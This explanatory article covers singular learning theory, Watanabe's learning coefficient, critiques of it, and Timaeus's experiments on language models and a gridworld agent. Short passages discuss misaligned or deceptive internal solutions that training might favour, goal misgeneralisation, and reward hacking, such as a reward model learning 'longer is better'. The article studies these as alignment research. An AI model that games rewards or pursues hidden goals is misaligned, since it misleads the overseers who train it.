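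Neural networks are singular. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by $a$, replaces negative values with zero, and multiplies the result by $b$. When $a$ is positive, the function depends only on the product $ab$, so the pairs (1, 6), (2, 3) and (3, 2) all give the same function. If $b$ is zero, the neuron contributes nothing, and $a$ can take any value. How much the weights can change without changing the function therefore varies from one solution to another.

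Classical statistics ignores this freedom and charges for every parameter. Let $L$ be the average loss per example, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The Bayesian information criterion, in one form, prefers the model with the lowest value of

$$nL + \frac{d}{2}\ln n,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of parameters. For a network with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 images of handwritten digits, the penalty is about 2.7 million. Guessing at random among the ten digits needs no parameters and costs $50{,}000 \times \ln 10$, or about 115,000. The criterion would choose random guessing over a network that gets every image right, yet networks of this size do well on new images.

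### The learning coefficient

Watanabe replaced $d/2$ with $\lambda$, the learning coefficient. It measures how fast the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does.

With one parameter and the loss $w^2$, the loss is below $\varepsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The volume is the length of that interval, $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$. For the loss $w^4$, it is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$. When $\varepsilon$ falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, the length falls from 0.02 to 0.0002 for $w^2$ and from 0.2 to 0.02 for $w^4$. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter therefore removes 99% of the good settings for $w^2$ but only 90% for $w^4$. The exponents of $\varepsilon$, 1/2 and 1/4, are the learning coefficients.

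In general, for small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\ln\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and the whole number $m$, the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction. Another way to read $\lambda$ is as the number of extra bits of information needed to specify parameters precisely enough to halve an already small error. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution in this sense.

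The loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ has a coefficient of 1, and a sum of $d$ such squares has $d/2$, which gives the classical penalty for regular models. But the loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ has a coefficient of only 1/4, despite its two parameters. For a product of powers like this one, the highest power determines the coefficient. Real loss functions are much more complicated, and Watanabe handled them with resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. It gives new coordinates $u$ in which the loss above its minimum looks like $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$ near each point, and the change of coordinates stretches volumes by a factor proportional to $u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}$. The coefficient is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ over all these coordinates, so it is always a fraction.

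### Accuracy against simplicity

A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those that predict the data well. The total weight it gives to a region depends both on how good the best settings there are and on how many nearby settings are almost as good. Watanabe's free energy formula combines the two. The free energy $F$ of a region is minus the logarithm of its weight, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and for large $n$

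$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n.$$

Learning favors the region with the lower free energy. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 30.

| Examples | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 179 | 307 | simple |
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,276 | simple |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,345 | complex |

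The accuracy term grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity term only with the logarithm of $n$, so the more accurate solution eventually becomes more probable. The odds change abruptly, from more than 1,000 to 1 for the simple solution at 19,000 examples to about 57,000 to 1 for the complex one at 21,000. This is a Bayesian phase transition. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, which would move the crossing point in a real model.

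When two solutions have the same loss, the odds between them depend only on their coefficients. With a million examples and coefficients that differ by 1, the odds favor the solution with the lower coefficient by roughly a million to one. The coefficient also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the expected error beyond the unavoidable minimum is $\lambda/n$. With a coefficient of 10 and 1,000 examples, this excess error is 0.01.

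### A version for trained networks

Watanabe's coefficient describes a whole model, and the most degenerate of the best solutions determines it. Training may arrive at a different solution, $w^*$. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a local version, which counts only the volume within a ball around $w^*$ small enough that no point in it has a lower loss. The paper proves that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves this local coefficient unchanged. Measures of flatness based on the curvature of the loss lack this property, because rescaling the weights can make the same function look flatter or sharper.

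Calculating the local learning coefficient exactly is out of reach for most networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by disturbing the weights and seeing how much the loss rises:

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln n}.$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on the training data, and the average is over random weights $w$ near $w^*$, drawn with probability proportional to

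$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The term with $\gamma$ keeps the weights close to $w^*$. Without it, the estimate is exact in the one-parameter examples. For the loss $w^2$, the average loss of the random draws is $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. For $w^4$, the average is $1/(4n\beta)$, which gives 1/4.

A large network has too many weights to draw from this distribution directly. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is much like ordinary training with added noise:

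1. Start at the trained weights $w^*$.
2. Take a small step that reduces the loss on a random batch of data, with a slight pull back towards $w^*$ and some random noise.
3. Record the loss and repeat, discarding the early steps.
4. Average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$.

The user still has to choose the step size, the strength of the pull and $n\beta$, which researchers do not always set by the formula. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) fixed $n\beta$ at 30 and ran eight chains of 4,000 steps, discarding the first 2,500 steps of each. It also looked for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the estimate hardly changed.

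Most of this theory predates Timaeus. Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient in 2001, proved the free energy formula and described the competition between local solutions. In 2013 he published the criterion from which the estimator derives. A team at the University of Melbourne, Monash University and Timaeus introduced the local coefficient and its estimator in a paper released two months before Timaeus launched. Hoogland told AXRP in 2024 that Murfet and his students focused on the theory while Timaeus focused on applying it.

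### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had worked on generalisation in neural networks, published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* in 2023. He accepted Watanabe's theorems but argued that people in AI safety wrongly took them to explain why neural networks generalise.

A network can fit its training data in many ways, most of which would do badly on new data, yet training usually finds one that does well. Redundant parameters don't explain this, because a network can typically fit the training images correctly and random labels on the test images at the same time. Since it has the capacity for bad solutions, something must favour the good ones. Skalse argued that singular learning theory shows only that a Bayesian learner favours solutions with a low learning coefficient. This would explain generalisation only if those solutions were also simple in the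 ordinary sense, which depends on how the parameters produce functions, and the theory makes almost no assumptions about that.

Skalse's example was a learner that fits polynomials with 15 parameters. The constant term is a single parameter, but the coefficient of $x^4$ is a product of five. He argued that this redundancy would make the learner prefer $x^4$ to simpler functions. Murfet wasn't sure which solution in that example had the lower learning coefficient, but agreed that one could construct a learner of the kind Skalse meant.

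Lau and colleagues did so in an appendix written partly in response. Their model has one parameter between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x).$$

Let $f_1$ be a very simple function, such as one that returns its input, and $f_2$ a random lookup table. If the truth is $f_1$, the loss grows like $(1-w)^2$ near the solution $w=1$, and the coefficient is 1/2. If the truth is $f_2$, the loss grows like $w^{16}$ near $w=0$, and the coefficient is 1/16. Suppose the mean squared difference between the two functions is 1. About 32% of the interval then matches the lookup table with a squared error below one in 100 million, but only about 0.001% matches the simple function that closely, so this model is strongly biased towards the random table.

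In reply to Skalse, Murfet separated two puzzles. One is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all. He thought singular learning theory came close to resolving this, subject to several technical questions. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the kinds of data people care about. He agreed that the theory was far from answering this, and that some introductory posts had given readers the wrong impression. He thought its value lay in helping to explain phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse agreed that it could help there.

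There are reasons to expect neural networks to behave better than the constructed examples. Hoogland pointed out that the redundancy in the polynomial model is much the same everywhere, whereas a network gains extra freedom when it computes something simple. For instance, a small ReLU network draws a line made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them disappears, and its position can shift without changing the function. Another commenter noted that if three neurons are enough for a task, a network with four has a spare one whose weights can vary. Skalse thought low coefficients almost certainly go with simplicity in neural networks. But he said this was an extra assumption, and that with it, the rest of the theory isn't needed to explain generalisation.

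Later work has supplied some facts about particular networks. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived exact formulas for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. With $d$ inputs, $p$ outputs and $K$ hidden neurons, a typical solution has

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\min\!\left(K(d+p-1),\; \tfrac{p\,d(d+1)}{2}\right).$$

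For 14 inputs and 7 outputs, a network with 10 hidden neurons has 210 weights and a coefficient of 100, slightly below the classical value of 105. With 100 hidden neurons it has 2,100 weights, but the coefficient is only 367.5, and more neurons don't increase it. This is an example of how adding parameters to a nonlinear network can stop adding complexity. It doesn't explain why the solutions networks find suit natural data, so the puzzle Murfet acknowledged is still open.

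### Finite data

Watanabe's results describe the limit of infinite data. Skalse found that limit uninteresting, because classical learning theory already guarantees that well-behaved learners generalise with unlimited data. Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that with finite data the errors can be enormous in models with many parameters, and that the formula requires an exact singularity.

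The loss $w^4 + 0.0001\,w^2$ shows why exactness matters. Its true coefficient is 1/2 because the second term dominates very close to zero, but only when $|w|$ is below 0.01, where the loss is below $2 \times 10^{-8}$. A million examples are too few to detect differences that small, so a learner will behave as if the coefficient were 1/4. The estimator measures the loss at the scale the data can resolve, so it would also give about 1/4, which is useful but differs from the coefficient in the theorem.

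Murfet answered that experiments have to settle how well the limit describes real training. He said that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with little data in small networks, but that nobody knew whether it would do so in large language models. The theory also assumes that the loss is analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Networks with ReLU activations don't satisfy this assumption, although smooth functions can approximate ReLU closely.

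### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, but real networks train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which a small random batch of data determines each step. Skalse didn't criticize the theory for this difference, because he thinks SGD behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. Murfet thought the difference was probably bigger than Skalse believed. More than two years later, *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) still described the match between SGD and the Bayesian posterior as a hypothesis with some support.

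Another mismatch is that the free energy formula compares solutions as the number of examples grows, while a network usually trains on a fixed dataset for more and more steps. Timaeus acknowledged in 2024 that a Bayesian transition need not be fast when measured in training steps. Cullen and colleagues study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later starts to generalise. They use the learning coefficient only to determine which solution is statistically preferable, and leave it to experiments to find when SGD moves there.

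The most direct theoretical progress comes from Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. Martin Larsson, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, studied a continuous version of noisy gradient descent that has already reached the lowest possible loss and drifts among equally good solutions. Take the loss $x^4y^2$, which is zero on both axes. Moving off the $x$-axis raises the loss like $y^2$, so solutions there have a coefficient of 1/2, while those on the $y$-axis have 1/4. Near the origin, the valley along the $x$-axis becomes wider and the noise has more room. As a result, a process that starts on the $x$-axis drifts inwards according to

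$$dx \approx -\frac{2}{x}\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB,$$

where $B$ is random noise. The pull is 2 at a distance of 1 and 20 at a distance of 0.1. The process eventually hits the $y$-axis, where the coefficient is lower, and stays there.

Larsson derived this example informally, then proved results for general analytic losses that point to the same behaviour, in which noisy descent keeps moving to solutions with lower coefficients until it reaches the one with the lowest coefficient accessible through a connected set of equally good solutions. This is weaker than Bayesian learning, which can compare solutions anywhere. Larsson has not proved that the process itself converges to the limit he describes. His model also requires an analytic loss and assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which isn't true of the noise in ordinary SGD.

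Another approach to the gap, cited in *Math for AI safety*, is Khan and Rue's derivation of SGD and many other training methods as approximations of a single Bayesian rule. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point that training passes through as its own small Bayesian model. This justifies using Bayesian tools to describe a network without assuming that its training was Bayesian, but it can't explain why training reached those points. As of 2026, the preference that the theory needs has a plausible mechanism, but no theorem covers the training of real networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still calls the theory's connection to stages in SGD training conjectural.

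### How accurate is the estimator?

Even if the theory applies, the estimates could be wrong. Replacing the small ball around $w^*$ with a soft pull may introduce error, and Lau and colleagues could only conjecture that it leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions. Sampling may also introduce error, because the usual proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient doesn't grow too fast. That assumption is false even for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and only multiply matrices together.

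Deep linear networks are nevertheless the best test, because mathematicians have calculated their coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues found good agreement in networks with up to 100 million parameters. But they compared their estimates with the lowest coefficient any solution could have, which might be below the true value for the solution they measured. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by generating solutions whose coefficients they could calculate, and then tested five sampling methods.

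Many runs of plain SGLD diverged at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero, and it consistently underestimated the coefficients of the most degenerate solutions. A version that uses the training technique RMSProp to adjust the step size for each weight was accurate over a wider range of settings and more often ranked solutions in the right order, though it tended to overestimate the coefficients of less degenerate solutions. When the step size was too large, this version failed conspicuously, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. This difference matters for language models, where nobody knows the right answer. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem, and they warn that linear networks may not show every kind of degeneracy.

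Measurements taken during training are also difficult because the network is usually not at a minimum yet. On a straight slope, the random weights drift downhill and their average loss falls below the starting loss. This makes the estimate negative, which is impossible for a learning coefficient. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) uses the variance of the loss instead, which doesn't require knowing the minimum. Evaluating the loss on small batches adds variance, which Cai estimates and subtracts. In small image classifiers, this noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at one point in training, and removing it revealed a dip and recovery hidden in the raw figures. The corrected variance still depends on the slope and on how far the weights are allowed to move, so Cai doesn't treat it as a true learning coefficient in the middle of training.

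The estimator is therefore more reliable for comparing similar networks than for estimating the coefficient of a single network. Lau and colleagues recommended using it for comparisons when the networks' true coefficients are unknown.

### The link to alignment

Developers align a model mainly by changing the data it learns from, but several internal solutions can fit the same data. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use the free energy formula to ask which of these solutions training would tend to produce.

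For example, a network might have to say whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. It could check the nesting, or it could just check that there are as many opening as closing brackets. The string "())(" has two of each but isn't correctly nested, so the methods disagree about it. If the training data contains no such strings, both methods get a perfect score. According to the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner would choose the method with the lower learning coefficient.

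Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about a case in which the simpler solution is misaligned. A Bayesian learner might then favor it even though the aligned solution fits the data better, as with the simpler solution in the table at 10,000 examples. This could happen even if the training data were entirely correct. If the solution SGD favors changes during training as a Bayesian learner's does when data accumulates, a model might keep the misaligned solution for part of its training. Whether it then moved to the aligned solution would depend on how much better that solution fit the data and how long training lasted.

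Because the coefficients depend on the data, developers could discourage an unwanted solution by adding or emphasising examples that raise its coefficient. Wang and Murfet tried this on the bracket task and changed how often networks learned each method. Hoogland's *SLT for AI Safety* describes the larger ambition. Patterns in the data shape the geometry of the loss, which shapes the course of training, which shapes the algorithm the network learns. If researchers could work backwards along even part of this chain, they could turn a requirement on the algorithm into a choice of training data.

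This argument needs more than the mathematics provides. SGD would have to share the Bayesian preference closely enough for the coefficients to predict which solutions it finds. Someone would also have to identify the aligned and misaligned solutions, which is easy with brackets but not in a large language model, where a deceptive solution might be one that nobody has seen. The theory does not imply that aligned solutions have low coefficients. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objections that such a deep understanding may be unnecessary or unattainable, and reply that a shallow, empirical one is unlikely to be enough for such a dangerous technology. Hoogland writes that progress on these questions would not guarantee safety by itself, and would leave more of the risk for other areas of safety research to deal with.

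## Timaeus's experiments on neural networks

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind most of Timaeus's experiments. Researchers model training as Bayesian learning, use singular learning theory to work out what a network should do, and then look for that behaviour in networks trained by gradient descent. Timaeus has used this method to publish both predictions and explanations of things people had already noticed.

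### From toy models to attention heads

In 2023 Chen, Murfet and colleagues tried the idea on very small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. They used a toy model of superposition, in which the network has to store more features than it can keep separate. Training moved from one plateau to the next in sudden steps, and the local learning coefficient rose as the loss fell. They proposed that a Bayesian phase transition underlies each step. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* describes this proposal as the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis".

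The next model was a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers. Each layer had eight attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers tracked the coefficient while training the model on ordinary text for 50,000 steps. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that the model went through distinct stages, that the coefficient could reveal boundaries between them that didn't show in the loss, and that the stages matched patterns in the data, such as common pairs of words. Timaeus had correctly predicted in 2023 that structure would form in stages, but the theory didn't specify which stages to expect, so the researchers had to identify them afterwards by examining the model.

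A single number for a whole network can't show which part is changing, so later in 2024 the group refined the coefficient by disturbing the weights of one head at a time or by measuring the loss on one kind of text, such as code. Heads that started out alike took on different roles, including matching brackets and continuing repeated phrases, and some specialised in code or natural language. The work also led the group to a previously undescribed circuit for "multigrams", which are combinations of tokens that tend to occur together. This counts in the method's favour, though the theory hadn't predicted the circuit.

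Another experiment came closer to testing the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. They memorised the tasks when the training data contained few distinct ones, and learned a general method when it contained many. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they learned the general method first and later replaced it with memorisation. The coefficient of the memorising solution grew with the number of tasks, which fits the free energy formula, since a more complex solution needs a larger gain in accuracy to be favoured. However, researchers already knew about the switch, so this was an explanation after the fact.

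### Susceptibilities

*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced a finer instrument. A susceptibility measures how one component of a network, usually an attention head, responds when a particular token in a particular context becomes slightly more common in the data. Nobody has to change the data to measure it. For a component $C$ and a token $y$ that follows the context $x$,

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big],$$

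where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, $L$ is the average loss on all text, and $\phi_C$ is how much the average loss rises when only the weights in $C$ move. The covariance is over random weights near the trained ones, which come from the same noisy sampler that estimates the learning coefficient. The calculation goes like this:

1. Draw many slightly disturbed versions of the network.
2. For each one, record the effect of disturbing the component and the loss on the token.
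3. Compute how strongly the two vary together, and reverse the sign.
4. Repeat for every head, which gives a list of numbers for each token in context.

In a simplified example, four draws disturb one head and raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the loss on a token rises three times as much, by 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, the token's susceptibility is −0.025. If the loss on the token doesn't change, its susceptibility is +0.0125. A negative value means the head matters more for that token than for text in general.

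In the 3-million-parameter transformer, *Structural Inference* found that the second-largest pattern of variation in these susceptibilities linked repeated phrases in the data to the heads of the induction circuit, which researchers already knew about. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "the" again, this circuit raises the probability of "cat". *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) then followed the susceptibilities through training and drew them as a map of tokens, which thickened along one axis as the circuit formed. The map also had a "spacing fin", a ridge of space characters arranged by how many spaces came before them.

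Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 sources. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens, which gave 510 clusters. An asterisk that means multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks italics, while the letters h, u and y share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the clusters and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members.

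Gordon and colleagues compared the 510 clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool that rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. They found a matching feature for 259 of the clusters, or 50.8%. The features came from Pythia-70M, a larger model, because none were available for Pythia-14M, so some of the mismatch may come from comparing two different networks. The matches are good evidence that the clusters are real, and also evidence that a method that doesn't use singular learning theory could have found about half of them.

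In 2023 Michaud and colleagues used a similar but simpler method, which groups tokens by the gradients of their loss and requires no random sampling of weights. Gordon and colleagues note that the two methods would be formally related if the loss had no degenerate directions. They didn't compare the two experimentally, so it is unclear how much the sampling helps.

Their theory explains why clusters should form. They break the statistics of text into "modes", roughly the separate reasons why a token might follow a context, and show that a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the network's responses to those modes. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore be near each other. But computing the modes would require the full probability distribution of real text, which nobody has, so they couldn't use the theory to predict the 510 clusters in advance. The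 derivation also depends on covariance being linear and doesn't use the learning coefficient.

The clusters from Pythia-14M held together when Gordon and colleagues measured them in larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they ran a new search in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358 clusters, even though one would expect a bigger model to respond to more patterns. They suggest that sampling becomes harder with more weights, distances become noisier with more heads, and a richer set of responses may blur the clusters together.

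### Influence functions

The same random draws can link one piece of data to another. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour on one example would change if another example had more weight in training. The classical formula is

$$\mathrm{IF}(i,j) = -\nabla \ell_j^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It requires inverting $H$, which is impossible in a singular model because the loss is flat in some directions. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse with a covariance:

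$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\ell_i(w),\, \ell_j(w)\big].$$

If the random changes that worsen the model's performance on one photograph of a terrier also worsen it on another, the model probably uses the same mechanisms for both, and training on one should improve its performance on the other. Statisticians had used this kind of covariance before. Kreer and colleagues made it local, so that it describes one trained network, and found a way to compute it for large models. For nonsingular models, the new formula agrees with the old one to a first approximation.

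In their main test, Kreer and colleagues retrained an image classifier with about 2 million parameters 100 times, each time on a random subset of the training images, and checked how well each method had predicted the resulting losses. The strongest alternative to the Bayesian method was EK-FAC, an approximation to the classical formula. The Bayesian method scored about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones, and both beat two methods that need less computation. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method. All the scores varied a lot with the random seed, which led the researchers to question the benchmark itself.

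The result for language was worse. They fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts and scored the methods in the same way:

| Method | Score (higher is better) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

Gradient similarity, the simplest of the three, multiplies the gradients of two examples together. It did nearly twice as well as the Bayesian method, whose score was the best found in a wide search over settings. The spreads are wide, so the ranking isn't certain. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampler, which they think researchers don't yet know how to tune for language models, and they expect to close it.

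Lee and colleagues took the method in a direction where the theory had something to say beforehand. Suppose that during a phase transition a Bayesian learner has probability $\pi_U$ of being in an old phase and $\pi_V$ of being in a new one. Switching between phases adds a term to the covariance of two losses:

$$\pi_U\,\pi_V\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the loss on example $i$ from one phase to the other. If both losses fall by 2, this term is 1 when the phases are equally likely, 0.36 when the odds are 9 to 1, and 0.04 when they are 99 to 1. Influence should therefore peak at transitions, most of all for the examples on which the two phases disagree, and it might also change sign.

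They checked this in a two-layer linear network that learned the properties of plants and animals. Such networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones, first telling animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early on, training on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow", since both are animals. Later it hurt, because the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Influence peaked when categories split. Retraining the network without "dog" gave a curve similar to the estimated one, and leaving an example out for a short period did the most damage when its estimated influence was highest.

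That last experiment is persuasive because it tests cause and effect. The predictions were rather loose, namely that influence *can* change sign and *may* peak. The new tool was also not essential here, since the classical formula, with a standard correction that makes $H$ invertible, showed the same trend, and Lee and colleagues could derive the curves exactly from the known mathematics of linear networks. In language models, they report sudden changes in influence for tokens such as brackets and repeated phrases, in line with the stages Timaeus had found earlier.

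### Patterning

If susceptibilities describe how data affects structure, one could run the calculation backwards and choose data that produces a desired structure. Wang and Murfet call this "patterning". Let $h$ describe the mix of training data, $\mu$ the measurements of internal structure and $\chi$ the table of susceptibilities. For small changes,

$$d\mu = \chi\, dh, \qquad\text{so}\qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

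where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is a generalised inverse that gives the smallest change in the data with the desired effect.

The researchers first tried the method on the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter transformer. They scored every training token by how strongly it engaged the circuit, then trained new models in which the high-scoring tokens had zero, one, two or four times their usual weight, with four models at each setting. Giving those tokens zero weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and giving them extra weight made the circuit appear sooner. Models with normal training usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those at the highest setting often had three. Suppressing the circuit also changed how the attention heads responded to numbers and parts of words.

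Unsurprisingly, removing repeated phrases hindered a circuit for repeating phrases. A short script that searches for repeated pairs of tokens could probably have done much the same job, but the main experiment doesn't include that comparison. In two smaller experiments, Wang and Murfet edited the text by hand. When they shortened every run of spaces to a single space, the spacing fin in the map of tokens broke up. When they replaced many closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, a new fin formed for brackets. These results support the premise that data shapes structure in predictable ways, but the experiments didn't require the equation.

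The bracket task, in which checking the nesting and counting the brackets both fit the training data, is a better test. Wang and Murfet measured, in 30 trained networks, how much each training string would raise the learning coefficient of each method. Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, which are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, should raise the coefficient for checking nesting. "Almost equal" strings, which have two extra brackets of one type and usually close brackets before opening them, should raise the coefficient for counting. Wang and Murfet added strings of each kind to the training data, trained 100 networks on each version, and tested them on strings that only a network that checks nesting gets right.

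| Training data | Effect on the learning coefficient | Average accuracy on the test strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Fell for both, mostly for nesting | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. This is probably Timaeus's best result, because the theory predicted in advance which algorithm the networks would learn, and it isn't obvious how anyone could have guessed that from the strings. The other intervention also pushed networks the right way, but for the wrong reason, because it made nesting less complex when it should have made counting more complex. Wang and Murfet suspect that the change in the data was too large for the equation, which describes tiny changes.

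Both interventions used only strings on which the two methods agree. This is attractive for alignment because the worry is often about cases that people can't label, as in ARC's example of the camera and diamond. But the researchers started with trained networks of both kinds and a test to distinguish them, and a developer worried about deception would probably have neither.

### A mouse in a grid

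Singular learning theory originally dealt with models that predict data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* extends it to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between an agent's average reward and the best it could get, and proves a version of the free energy formula for this case. The proof needs a condition that holds when nothing in the environment is random after the starting position is set, and the researchers can relax this condition only slightly.

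The researchers therefore predicted that regret would fall in sudden steps separated by plateaus, and that the learning coefficient would rise at each step as the agent's policy became more complex. They tested this with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In 25 training runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

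The mouse first learned to go up or left at random, which eventually leads to the corner. It then learned to head for the corner, picking up the cheese if it lay on a suitable route. Finally, it learned to go straight for the cheese wherever it was. The average coefficient was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The estimates varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 85 in the last phase, but the coefficient clearly rose from phase to phase.

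The predictions held, though they weren't very risky, because researchers had seen stages in reinforcement learning before and Timaeus had already seen the coefficient rise in other networks. A plot of regret alone would locate the transitions, but the coefficient adds evidence that the later policies are more complex. The coefficient also fell slowly during the last phase while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that training was simplifying how the network represented the same policy.

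If training had stopped in the middle phase, the mouse would have kept going to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. This is a small example of goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues something other than what its designers wanted. The paper applies the same reasoning to reward hacking. A model that learns to score answers from people's preferences might settle on a simple rule such as "longer is better", and training another model against those scores would amplify the mistake. This argument comes from the theory and isn't tested by the mouse experiment.

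### Billions of parameters

In its review of 2024, Timaeus announced that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". It described estimating the learning coefficient, for which a few hundred random draws often gave consistent measurements even in large models. Borrowing methods from modern optimisers made the settings easier to choose. Timaeus did not name a model of that size or report any findings about one. Knowing that the method runs and gives stable numbers is useful, but it is little evidence of what the numbers mean.

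Kreer and colleagues later ran Bayesian influence functions on Pythia-2.8B, where the method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at comparing 400 training texts with 18 queries. Most of that advantage comes from EK-FAC's long setup time, which would matter less with more queries. The method linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three", so it picked up relationships of meaning between individual tokens. When the researchers asked which training texts had most influenced a whole answer, neither method gave results that a person could easily interpret. Retraining models of this size wasn't feasible, so they couldn't check accuracy with the kind of test that the method did poorly on in Pythia-14M.

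*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) cites work that applies the learning coefficient and related methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model of 9 billion. The 6.9-billion-parameter study, by Urdshals and colleagues, does compare the coefficient with another property of a model, how far it can be compressed. Timaeus had hoped to reach tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions.

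Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, point out that nobody had compared these estimates in a large language model with a mechanism identified by other means. They made that comparison in Pythia-1B, again with brackets. By removing or altering parts of the model and seeing what failed, they found a circuit for closing brackets that uses 26 of the model's 144 components, which include its attention heads. They separately measured the geometry of all 144 components and compared the results with the circuit.

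At the end of training, removing components with higher learning coefficients tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.64. This is a success for Timaeus's approach, found by a group outside Timaeus. On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

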